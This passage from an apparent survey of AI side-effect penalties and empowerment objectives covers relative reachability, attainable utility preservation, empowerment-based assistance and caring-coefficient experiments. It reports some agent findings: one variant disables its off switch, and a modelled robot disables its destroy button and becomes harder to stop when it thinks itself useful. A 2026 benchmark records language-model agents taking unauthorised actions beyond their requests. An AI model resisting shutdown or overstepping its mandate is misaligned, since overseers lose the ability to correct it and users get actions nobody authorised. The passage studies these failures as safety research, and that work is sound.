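This is the same minimum as in the negative-change score, applied to the agent's own future tasks. It can never exceed $\gamma^{n'}$, which is what the baseline policy would earn, so no other policy can collect more auxiliary reward at any step, which removes the incentive to interfere. In the sushi test, the exact version of the agent interfered once per episode without the baseline and never with it. For a version that estimated the values with a neural network, the baseline reduced interferences from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The baseline did not make either version worse at avoiding side effects in the other tests.

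The proof requires a deterministic world. Suppose a visitor has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase, and a later task is worth 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. If chance works independently in the real room and the imagined one, an agent that does nothing scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ on average, because the vase has to survive in both rooms. An agent that keeps the visitor out scores $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$, so it again has a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the same random outcomes in both rooms, so that the visitor knocks over the vase in both or in neither. They don't know how to do this outside a simulation, because nobody can rerun the same visit in the real world.

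### Penalties based on the agent's own abilities

The 2018 paper that compared the reference states also introduced relative reachability, a penalty for losing access to possible states of the world. Let $R(x;y)$ be the discounted ease with which the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, which is 1 if it is already there and 0 if it can never get there. With $s'$ now standing for the reference state and $s$ for the current one, the penalty is

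$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. Krakovna and colleagues designed it to be sensitive to how much damage the agent does. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can still return to the reference state, is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. In the box world described earlier, the agent with that simpler penalty pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability was higher for the corner, since every state with the box elsewhere became unreachable, and the agent took the longer route.

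This penalty has the same form as the expected loss in the negative-change score but differs in whose prospects it measures. That difference also determined the result of the Peanut test.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could still get on that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

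$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

The agent receives its task reward minus $\lambda$ times this penalty, which is first divided by a scale factor so that the size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in the box test. They take this as a sign that many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals can usually still pursue the one its designers should have given it. The weight $\lambda$ has to stay moderate. Reaching the goal square ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so with $\lambda$ above 1 it never finished its task.

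Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it also applies when the agent becomes more able to pursue a goal. Turner and colleagues had the off switch in mind. An agent about to be switched off can improve its prospects on almost every goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage this. In their tests, the variant that counted only losses disabled the switch. The full version, which planned ahead with a model of its world, left the switch alone and also behaved as intended in the other four tests. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want. For example, the agent would probably be penalised for turning on an oven for the next cook.

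Later work has applied these ideas beyond such small environments. Alamdari and colleagues report that a version of attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary reward worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated environment, and suggest considering other agents there too. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the comparison with a cautious default action to agents built on language models. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjust the weight on the penalty as harm occurs. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid driving over animals when their instructions don't mention the harm. Every model ran over wild animals more often than farm animals.

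### Whether the agent should help

In their later work (2024), Alamdari and colleagues favour rewarding help. They describe a well-aligned agent as one that pursues its own goals in a way that contributes to the welfare of the whole group, rather than just leaving everyone as they were. In the Cookies test, the negative-change score, which only penalises harm, would have given the agent no reason to turn on the oven. Penalising only harm also does little for people who start out badly off. If the blender is already broken when the robot arrives, the robot earns nothing for mending it, even if the repair takes a single step. Expected return also depends only on the final state, so using it avoids the problems of choosing a reference state.

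One argument against rewarding help is that these methods were meant to prevent harm. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to capture the rule "do no harm", and they assume that an agent should depart from the default only to do its task. Unrequested help can also exceed what anybody authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks for language-model agents, counts expanding the scope of a request as collateral damage, along with writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. Of 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included at least one such unauthorised action. An agent rewarded for helping would have another reason to go beyond its instructions.

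A harm-only score is also safer when the designer has misjudged what people want. No final state can score higher than the initial one, whatever value functions the set contains, so a mistaken value function can't by itself give the robot a reason to rearrange the kitchen. If the score is expected return instead, and the designer wrongly believes that most students want a hot oven, the robot will heat it every evening. Neither rule protects a student whose allergy is missing from the set. The experiments of Alamdari and colleagues don't measure how much safer the harm-only score is, since their agents had accurate value functions.

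The harm-only score seems the better default for an agent that knows little about the people who come after it, but the case for rewarding help gets stronger as its estimates improve. A designer could also compromise by giving gains a fraction of the weight of losses. At a quarter of the weight, the two steps saved in Cookies would count for half a point, so the agent would turn on the oven only if $\alpha_2$ were above 2.

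## How can others' freedom of action be scored without knowing their goals?

To work out another person's value function, a designer first has to guess what that person wants. The guess may be poor in a kitchen shared by students the designer doesn't know. But a designer who can't tell whether the next student will make soup or bread may still know that she needs a working stove for either. Measures of agency use this kind of knowledge to score what she could do in the kitchen, whatever she wants.

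### Counting what others can still start

The simplest measure starts from a list of options, the tasks that others can start only from certain states. Alamdari and colleagues call those states the option's initiation set $\mathcal{I}$, and nothing else about the option enters the reward:

$$r_{\text{option}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{\mathcal{I}} P(\mathcal{I})\,\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{I}}(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

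Here $\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{I}}(s')$ is 1 if the option can start in the final state and 0 otherwise, and $P(\mathcal{I})$ is the probability that somebody will attempt this option next. The sum is therefore the probability that the next person can start the option they attempt.

Suppose the next student is equally likely to want to fry an egg, boil pasta, make toast or bake bread. The sum is 1 if she could start all four, and 3/4 if the robot has used the last egg. Suppose also that $\alpha_1$ and $\gamma$ are 1, and that fetching more eggs takes the robot three steps, which lose it three points. Fetching them raises the sum by a quarter, so the robot will do it only if a quarter of $\alpha_2$ is more than three, which means $\alpha_2$ must be above 12. Alamdari and colleagues describe $\alpha_2$ as a budget, the amount of negative reward that the agent will accept so that an option can go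 ahead. When they tried the reward in a small mail room, an agent with a larger budget carried a shared key farther for the sake of others.

The behavior the reward encourages depends on which options are on the list. If the list contains only options that people could have started before the robot came, the robot can at best preserve those options. If it also contains making a smoothie, and the blender is broken, the robot has a reason to fix the blender. Options can also have negative weights. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, a negative weight on a deer's option of eating the plants in a vegetable garden might lead the acting agent to build a fence.

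The count is the same whether dinner takes ten steps or forty, because an option either can start or can't. A variant pairs each initiation set with a value function $V$, and on the last step the agent receives

$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \alpha_2 \sum_{\langle\mathcal{I},V\rangle} P(\langle\mathcal{I},V\rangle)\,\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{I}}(s')\,V(s')$$

With this variant, salt on the top shelf lowers the score if the next cook is short. But negative values, such as −10 for a ten-step dinner, would reward the robot for hiding the food, because a dinner that nobody can start contributes 0. The designer can avoid this by making a finished dinner worth, say, 50 points minus one for every step. A ten-step dinner then contributes 40 times its probability, a forty-step dinner contributes 10 times its probability, and an impossible dinner contributes 0. However, the designer must now guess how much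 each task is worth to the person doing it, which is the kind of guess that counting was meant to avoid.

Even a plain count of options depends on how the designer divides them up. If all options are equally probable, replacing "bake" with "bake bread", "bake buns" and "bake a cake" means the oven adds three options to the count instead of one.

### Empowerment

Empowerment needs no list of tasks. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, borrowing the idea of channel capacity from information theory, where it means the largest amount of information that a noisy line can carry. In their version the message sent is a person's sequence of actions, the message received is the state of the world some steps later, and the line is the environment in between. In the notation of Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, the empowerment of a state is

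$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}_T\mid s)} \Big[\,H(S_T\mid s) - H(S_T\mid \vec{A}_T, s)\,\Big]$$

where $\vec{A}_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $S_T$ is the state after them, and $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The first term is the uncertainty about the final state for somebody who doesn't know what the person did, and the second is what remains for somebody who does. The difference, called mutual information, is the part that her actions decide. The maximum is over all the ways in which she might choose among her action sequences. This imagined way of choosing serves only to measure the state and needn't resemble how she behaves.

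Suppose a student can make any one of $k$ dishes for certain, each by a different sequence of actions. If she picks each with probability $1/k$, the first term is $\log_2 k$ and the second is 0, because her actions determine the dish. No other choice of probabilities gives a larger difference, so her empowerment is $\log_2 k$ bits. That is 2 bits for four dishes, 3 for eight, and 0 for one.

Unreliable equipment lowers empowerment. Suppose an oven has one setting for baking and another for grilling. If faulty wiring makes each setting equally likely to bake or grill, both results are still possible, but the setting doesn't affect which one occurs. Both terms are then 1 bit, and the empowerment is 0. If the oven does the wrong thing one time in ten, the second term is 0.47 bits, and the empowerment is 0.53 bits.

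Empowerment also differs from the reachability measures described earlier. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that a state can remain accessible only because other agents bring it about. If a robot brings a student her dinner every evening whatever she does, "dinner is on the table" remains a reachable state, but her empowerment falls because her actions no longer affect whether there is dinner.

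### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Du and colleagues made empowerment the auxiliary reward of an assistant:

$$R(s_a,s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. The original reward covers general concerns such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ corresponds to a caring coefficient. The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant guesses a person's goal from her actions and helps her reach it. Du and colleagues describe a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry a person along it, but that makes her passive. Rewarding empowerment favours moving the objects so that she can walk wherever she likes.

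They compared the two approaches in a grid world where a simulated person was walled in by blocks that only the assistant could move. For each method, they ran 100 trials with random goals. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached her goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in those successful trials.

| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
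|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

The assistant that inferred goals failed when it put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and the trial ran to its limit of 1,000 steps. A real person would probably have shown annoyance, so the test may exaggerate how often goal inference fails. It is clearer that an assistant helps less efficiently when it doesn't know the goal. In the centre, people with the empowering assistant took almost twice as many steps as those whose assistant had a short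 and correct list of goals.

Du and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's inputs but couldn't see the landing site. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot that had the empowerment bonus and 50 with one that did not, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. The bonus raised the average rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%, mainly because the copilot steadied the craft. Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for leaving them in control, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but Du and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

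True empowerment would have taken too long to compute during play, so the program in this study simulated ten random flights from the current state and used the variance of the craft's final positions as the bonus. Because the player and copilot flew the same craft, this measured how controllable it was for the two of them together, which is not quite the same as the player's own control. When the bonus's weight, $c_{\text{emp}}$, was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can reach more positions while hovering than after landing.

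### Choice measured from the outside

To compute a person's empowerment, an assistant needs to know which actions she has and must be able to simulate their effects. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, looked for measures that an assistant could estimate just by watching. They call the person (or program) that needs help the leader. Its discrete choice is the number of states that it may be in after $n$ steps. Its entropic choice is the entropy of that future state, which takes probabilities into account:

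$$EC^n(s_t) = H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t)$$

Immediate choice, the version that takes the least computation, covers only one step and assumes that different actions lead to different states, so it equals the entropy of the leader's policy, $H(\pi_L(a\mid s_t))$. In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals empowerment calculated with the leader's actual policy instead of the one that maximizes it. The helper's own movements also add variety to the state of the world, so Franzmeyer and colleagues hold the helper's actions fixed when they calculate entropic choice. Otherwise the helper could raise its reward by moving at random.

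The case for rewarding choice without knowing the goal rests on a theorem by Alexander Turner and co-authors. Under certain symmetry conditions, if one action leads to a larger set of future states than another, it is the better action for most possible reward functions. So more choice will probably help a leader whose goal is unknown, although it may not help a given leader.

In two tests on a small grid, rewarding a helper for increasing the leader's measured choice could either help or hinder the leader. In the first, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In the second, the door was open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked far enough ahead, and gave enough weight to later choice, opened the door in the first test and kept out of the way in the second. A helper that looked only a short way ahead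 blocked the mouth of the corridor. Because a dead end offers few places to go, keeping the leader out raised its measured choice but also kept it from the apple. The method of Du and colleagues was just as sensitive to how far ahead it looked. With a look-ahead of three steps, it opened the door but also blocked the corridor, and with one step or twelve, it never opened the door.

In larger tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice. One was a foraging game in which two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader averaged 55.3% of the maximum immediate choice and collected 94.3% of the possible reward. With a partner that acted at random, it averaged 19.1% and collected 4.0%. A helper trained only to raise the leader's choice was about as useful as one that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers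 trained on choice protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because choice gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the shared reward changed only when somebody caught the leader. But in both games they calculated the choice score directly from the leader's policy, so these results don't show that a helper could learn the score by watching the leader.

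Because immediate choice is calculated from the leader's actual policy, it also depends on how unpredictable the leader is, as well as how free. A student who always makes the same omelette has a policy with no entropy, so her immediate choice is 0, even though she could cook anything in the book. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this extreme case by assuming that the leader always acts with some randomness. The same problem affects effective empowerment, which is Yang and colleagues' term for the version of empowerment without the maximum. They say that Du's group and most later work have used this version.

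Later research has mostly tried to make empowerment easier to estimate. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell pairs of observations that belong together from pairs matched at random. On the moderately and very complex versions of the block-moving test, its assistant earned much higher rewards than the 2020 method of Du and colleagues. They had reported success on a small grid, but on these more crowded grids their method did worse than an assistant acting at random. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and Tuyls, 2025) applies empowerment to language models that help people write code.

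### Power as the capability to attain goals

Alamdari and colleagues object that empowerment itself may depend on features of the world that nobody is interested in controlling, a problem that better estimates don't solve. Suppose a student can make four dishes, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment, and can also set twenty light switches on the kitchen wall. The switches have $2^{20}$ possible settings, so they add 20 bits. If the stove broke, a robot that maximised her empowerment would install three more switches before repairing it, because the switches would add 3 bits and the repair only 2.

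Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reply by measuring the capability to attain goals. A goal $g$ is a set of states, for instance all those in which there is an omelette on the table. A person's capability for that goal in state $s$ is

$$C^{g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C^{g}(s')\right] & \text{if } s \notin g \text{ and } s \text{ is not terminal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

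where $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1 and the average is over next states, assuming that she is trying to attain $g$. This is a discounted probability of success, like the value that Krakovna and colleagues gave to a future task, but it depends on how the person really behaves instead of on the best policy. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, an omelette that takes ten steps and works eight times in ten has a capability of 0.72.

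Her power is then

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} C^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

with $\mathcal{G}$ the set of goals that she might have and $\zeta$ a number greater than 1. If she can attain any of $k$ goals for certain and immediately, and no others, her power is $\log_2 k$ bits, as with empowerment.

### Why the formula has this shape

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for power from axioms, conditions that they think any reasonable measure should meet. Four of these imply that the measure is an increasing function of $\sum_g f(C^g)$, for some increasing function $f$. First, the measure must not depend on how the goals are labeled. Second, it must increase continuously with each capability. Third, if two situations offer the same capability for some goal, that goal must not affect which situation ranks higher. Fourth, adding a goal that she can't reach at all must not change the measure.

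Two further axioms determine the form of $f$. First, moving capability from a goal that is hard for her to an easier one must increase her power, so $f$ must curve upwards. Second, if the same delay reduces all her capabilities in two situations by the same factor, it must not change which situation gives her more power. Together with the treatment of unreachable goals, these axioms require $f(C) = C^\zeta$ with $\zeta > 1$.

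Heitzig and Potham use a logarithm because they require that a person's power over unconnected activities add up. Suppose the student can choose among four dishes and, independently, between two radio stations. There are eight joint goals, such as soup with jazz, and the capability for each is the product of the capabilities for its parts. The sum over joint goals is therefore the product of the two separate sums, $4 \times 2 = 8$. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so her power in the combined situation (3 bits) equals her power over dinner (2 bits) plus her power over the radio (1 bit).

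The axioms for capability are less restrictive. They imply that capability depends on an average of some increasing function of the next state's capability, but they don't determine which function. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest one and call the choice pragmatic. The discounted probability is therefore a convenient assumption, while the sum of powers and its logarithm follow from the axioms.

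The axiom that favours reliable goals is the easiest one for a critic to reject. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) illustrates it by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Suppose one student has two recipes that always work. Her sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. Another student has two unreliable recipes, each of which produces one of two dishes with equal probability, and all four dishes are different. Her sum is $4 \times (1/2)^{\zeta}$. With $\zeta = 1$ this is also 2, but with $\zeta = 2$ it is 1, so her power is 0 bits. Someone who enjoys surprises might still prefer the second student's position. Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$ for mathematical convenience, because it gives the measure a symmetrical range in a simple case, and not because of evidence about what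 people prefer.

### Allowing for human mistakes

The maximum in the definition of empowerment assumes, in effect, that a person can make full use of her options. Heitzig and Potham instead calculate capability from a model of how she behaves when she has a given goal, including the mistakes she makes. This affects how many options a robot should offer.

Suppose the robot puts $k$ buttons on a panel, each for a different dish, and that a student is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to press the right one as any particular wrong one. Her chance of getting the dish she wants is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$. Leaving discounting aside, her power is greatest when

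$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta = 3$, the right button is about twenty times as likely as any one wrong button. If $\zeta$ is 2, the best panel has 19 buttons:

| Dishes on the panel | Chance that she gets the one she wants | Her power in bits | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 | 6.6 |

Heitzig and Potham conclude that their robot would avoid overwhelming people, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could. They are right that their robot would offer fewer options, but a menu of 19 dishes with a 53% chance of getting the right one is still not very considerate. At the best $k$, the chance of success is about $(\zeta-1)/\zeta$ when $\beta$ is large, so $\zeta = 2$ gives roughly one half. A designer who wanted her to succeed nine times in ten would need $\zeta$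 to be about 10.

The robot also has a reason to ask for confirmation when the student can make mistakes. Suppose it will cook one of two dishes on command, she presses the wrong button one time in ten, and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, her capability for the dish she wants is 0.891. If it asks once whether she is sure, and starts again when her answers disagree, she gets the wrong dish only by making two mistakes in a row, and her capability is 0.964. A second request would lower it to 0.958, because each extra question takes time and gives her another chance to make a mistake. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham gave two as the best number of requests for the same figures, but under their newer formula the best number is one.

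For a similar reason, the robot gains by making binding commitments. If a student believes a button might do anything, she can't plan with it. Once the robot commits to washing the pans whenever she presses the blue button, she can count on clean pans. Her capability then rises for every goal that needs them, even if the robot doesn't know which of those goals she has.

Other consequences are less welcome. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. An active button gives the person one more option, but if she presses it, she loses the robot's help, temporarily if she pauses it and permanently if she destroys it. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button active unless it expects her to use the buttons too often or believes that its help adds a great deal to her power. A robot that believes it is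 very useful would therefore be harder to stop. Heitzig and Potham also expect, without a formal analysis, that the robot would withhold the means of self-harm from somebody likely to use them, and that it might become much more powerful, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

Like expected return, this measure counts help that may not last. A dinner that the robot cooks on request adds as much to a person's power as one she cooks herself, even after she has forgotten how to cook. Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot plan as if there were a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even work to reduce people's power. The robot would then have a reason to keep her in practice.

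Most of this comes from proofs about very small models. The evidence from simulation is one experiment in the 2025 paper, with one robot and one simulated person in a grid world. The person's way to her goal was blocked by a locked door that only the robot could open, and the robot didn't know what the goal was. Every open square counted as a possible goal, and $\zeta$ was 2. The robot first learned a model of how the person would head for each square, then its own policy, with her power as its only reward. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. This shows that a robot can learn a sequence of useful steps from such a reward, but not that the reward is better than simpler measures, since a robot rewarded for the number of squares she could reach would have had the same reason to open the door.

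### Which goals, and whose mistakes

The reply to the light-switch objection works only with a suitable set of goals. If the goals are dishes, "there is an omelette on the table" is a single goal however the switches are set, so extra switches add nothing. But if every state of the kitchen is a separate goal, all $2^{20}$ switch settings count again. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a one-step choice, their measure is at least as high as empowerment if every state is a goal, $\zeta = 1$ and the person never makes mistakes. The grid experiment could treat every square as a goal because a person might plausibly want to go to any of them. For richer settings, Heitzig and Potham would derive the goals from what language models have learned about what people generally want, which would not require data about any one person.

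Choosing a sensible set of goals doesn't settle how much each one matters. The first axiom requires the measure to treat all goals alike, so being able to reach the telephone in an emergency counts no more than being able to make a particular pudding. Heitzig and Potham mention that a robot could weight the goals by how likely the person is to have them, and revise the weights as it learns more about her. This would make the measure more sensible, but the robot would again be guessing what she wants.

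The model of human behaviour can also underrate or overrate what people can do. In the button panel example, a robot that believes $\beta$ is 1 offers a student two dishes instead of nineteen. If she is as accurate as the student in the table, the robot has withheld seventeen dishes because it underrated her. Heitzig and Potham worry more about the opposite error, which they call wishful thinking, in which training gives the robot a convenient but inaccurate picture of what people can do. A robot that believes a student can follow any recipe on the shelf will credit her with every dish in the books, so it will have no reason to teach her to cook.

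## What changes as the caring coefficient rises?

Whichever score the designer chooses, the caring coefficient sets how much it counts relative to the robot's own task. With $\alpha_1$ at 1, an agent with $\alpha_2 = 3$ will give up as many as three points of its own reward to raise the score for others by one, while an agent with $\alpha_2 = 0.1$ will give up at most a tenth of a point. Alamdari and colleagues studied how behaviour changes between such values using Craft World, a grid modelled on Minecraft, where agents collect tools and materials and build things.

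### One key and two boxes

Two agents each have to make a box, which takes wood, a hammer and the key to the factory. There is only one key, and an agent can put it down in only two places. An agent loses a point for every step and cannot leave until it has made its box. In the main version, the acting agent finishes before the next agent comes in, and the acting agent's auxiliary reward is the next agent's value function.

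On its way out, the acting agent can put the key down or take it along. If it takes the key, the next agent can't make a box. The acting agent can also carry spare wood and a spare hammer to the factory, so that the next agent only has to fetch the key. It loses an extra 12 points by leaving spare wood there.

Alamdari and colleagues kept $\alpha_1$ at 1 and trained the acting agent 700 times while raising $\alpha_2$ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At $\alpha_2 = 0$, the agent left with the key. With a small positive coefficient, it put the key down on its way to the exit, which took little or no extra effort and helped the next agent a great deal. As $\alpha_2$ rose further, the agent did more work for the next agent, eventually delivering supplies for it and putting the key down near its entrance.

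By then the two agents' average reward had fallen, because the acting agent was losing more than the next agent gained. "Too much caring does not yield maximal reward for the collective!" Alamdari and colleagues remark. The experiment was set up to allow this, because the next agent could have fetched its own wood and lost less reward than the acting agent lost by delivering it. The result shows that an agent can be too considerate, but not how often this would happen in real tasks.

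### Both agents in the grid at once

Alamdari and colleagues also ran a version in which the two agents act at the same time, without the spare materials. Only the acting agent learns. The other follows fixed rules. It picks up the key if it can, then the hammer, then wood, makes its box, puts the key down near the exit and leaves. If the key is missing, it collects everything else and waits near the exit until the key is back.

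| Caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ | What the acting agent does | Its own return | The other agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Makes its box, then puts the key back | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits while the other agent makes its box first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The two thresholds follow from the returns. The agent has no preference between leaving with the key and putting it back when

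$$-24 - 123\,\alpha_2 = -25 - 33\,\alpha_2$$

which gives $\alpha_2 = 1/90$, or about 0.011. Putting the key back costs the agent one point and is worth 90 to the other, so even a very slight concern is enough. Waiting costs the acting agent eight more points and saves the other agent eight. Setting $-25 - 33\,\alpha_2$ equal to $-33 - 25\,\alpha_2$ gives $\alpha_2 = 1$.

The lower threshold depends heavily on how the designers scored failure. The other agent gets −123 when it has no key, and −100 of that is a penalty for not completing its task. If the penalty were $p$ points instead, returning the key would raise the other agent's score by $p - 10$, and the threshold would be $1/(p-10)$. With $p = 12$, the threshold would be one half. With $p$ below 10, no positive coefficient would make the agent return the key, because the other agent would score higher by failing after 23 steps than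 by succeeding after 33.

### Why the trend always has the same direction

In both experiments, raising $\alpha_2$ never made the other agent worse off or the acting agent better off. Alamdari and colleagues saw the same trend with their other formulas. A short proof shows this trend must hold for any agent that finds its best policy.

Let $x$ be the return that a policy earns on the agent's own task, and $y$ the score that it earns for others. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the agent maximises $x + \alpha y$. Suppose that its best policy earns $(x, y)$ when the coefficient is $\alpha$, and $(x', y')$ when it is some higher number $\alpha'$. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own coefficient:

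$$x + \alpha y \;\ge\; x' + \alpha y' \qquad\text{and}\qquad x' + \alpha' y' \;\ge\; x + \alpha' y$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling $x$ and $x'$ leaves

$$(\alpha' - \alpha)(y' - y) \;\ge\; 0$$

Since $\alpha'$ is larger than $\alpha$, $y'$ cannot be smaller than $y$, so the score for others never falls. Rearranging the original inequalities then gives

$$\alpha\,(y' - y) \;\le\; x - x' \;\le\; \alpha'\,(y' - y)$$

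If $\alpha$ is zero or more, the left-hand side is zero or more, so $x'$ cannot exceed $x$. The agent's own return never rises.

The result holds whatever $y$ measures, including expected return, worst-case return, the negative-change score and a count of options. But it applies only to the score, so if the designer has a student's value function wrong, a higher coefficient will raise the wrong number and may leave the student worse off. The pattern can also fail if the agent has not finished learning.

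The same inequalities show how the total return changes. Suppose there is one other agent, whose value function the designer knows, and no discounting. At $\alpha = 1$ the agent maximises $x + y$, the sum of the two returns, so no higher coefficient can raise the total. When the coefficient rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$, the agent gives up between $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ points for each point the other gains. With each change of behaviour, it therefore loses less than the other gains if the coefficient is below 1, and more if it is above 1. As the coefficient rises from zero, the total can only rise or stay level until the coefficient reaches 1, and after that it can only fall or stay level.

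This explains the middle range where Alamdari and colleagues found the highest total. It also shows that the deliveries that reduced the total in Craft World must have begun at some $\alpha_2$ above 1, though the text gives no figure. When both agents acted at once, the later switch came at exactly 1, where a loss of eight points was offset by a gain of eight, and the total stayed at −58. If the score averages over several people who will all use the kitchen, the coefficient that maximises the total is the number of people instead of 1.

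### Jumps, and compromises that never happen

A policy's $x$ and $y$ don't depend on the coefficient $\alpha$, so plotting $x + \alpha y$ against $\alpha$ gives a straight line that starts at height $x$ and has slope $y$. Each policy has one such line, and the agent follows the policy whose line is highest. The agent only needs policies that always take the same action in the same state, and a small grid has a finite number of these. The highest line therefore changes only at a finite number of crossings, and the agent's policy stays the same between them.

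In the version with both agents present, a designer could raise $\alpha_2$ from 0.012 to 0.99 without any effect. Raising it to 1.01 would make the agent stand aside and lose eight points. So a designer who sees no change after a small increase hasn't learned much about what the next one will do. Behaviour can change gradually when the robot controls an amount, such as how much milk it leaves, and each extra glass matters less to the students than the one before.

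Jumps also mean that the agent may skip a reasonable compromise altogether. Suppose the robot has finished cooking and can leave its pans dirty, put them in water to soak, or wash them. These invented returns are for the robot and for the one student who cooks next:

| What the robot does | Its own return | The student's return | $x + \alpha y$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ | At $\alpha = 0.4$ | At $\alpha = 1$ |
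|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pans dirty | −12 | −20 | −14 | −20 | −32 |
| Soaks them | −15 | −18 | −16.8 | −22.2 | −33 |
| Washes them | −16 | −10 | −17 | −20 | −26 |

The robot won't choose to just soak the pans at any coefficient, even though soaking is better for the student than leaving them dirty and takes the robot less time than washing up. Soaking takes the robot three steps and saves the student two, so it beats leaving the pans only if $\alpha$ is above 1.5. Going on to wash them takes one more step and saves her another eight, which is worthwhile as soon as $\alpha$ is above 1/8. So if the coefficient is high enough to justify soaking the pans, the robot will wash them too.

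A designer might still want the pans soaked, perhaps because the robot is due in another kitchen after fifteen steps. A weight can't express this, but the designer can instead set a limit, so that the robot does the best it can for the student in at most fifteen steps. The limit has to apply every evening. If it applies only on average, the robot does better by washing the pans three evenings out of four and leaving them dirty on the fourth, which also averages fifteen steps and gives the student an average of −12.5 instead of −18.

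### What the key was worth in the mail room

The mail-room experiment by Alamdari and colleagues uses the options reward, so the caring coefficient multiplies the probability that the next agent can start its task. Five agents, A to E, may want to collect a package from a locked mail room. The acting agent collects its own package and then must leave the key in Room 1, Room 2 or the Common Area. Only C and D can enter Room 1, all except E can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the Common Area. All five are equally likely to come next.

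| Where the key ends up | Agents who can reach it | Auxiliary reward at $\alpha_2 = 1$ | At $\alpha_2 = 5$ | At $\alpha_2 = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Room 2 | 80% | 0.8 | 4 | 20 |
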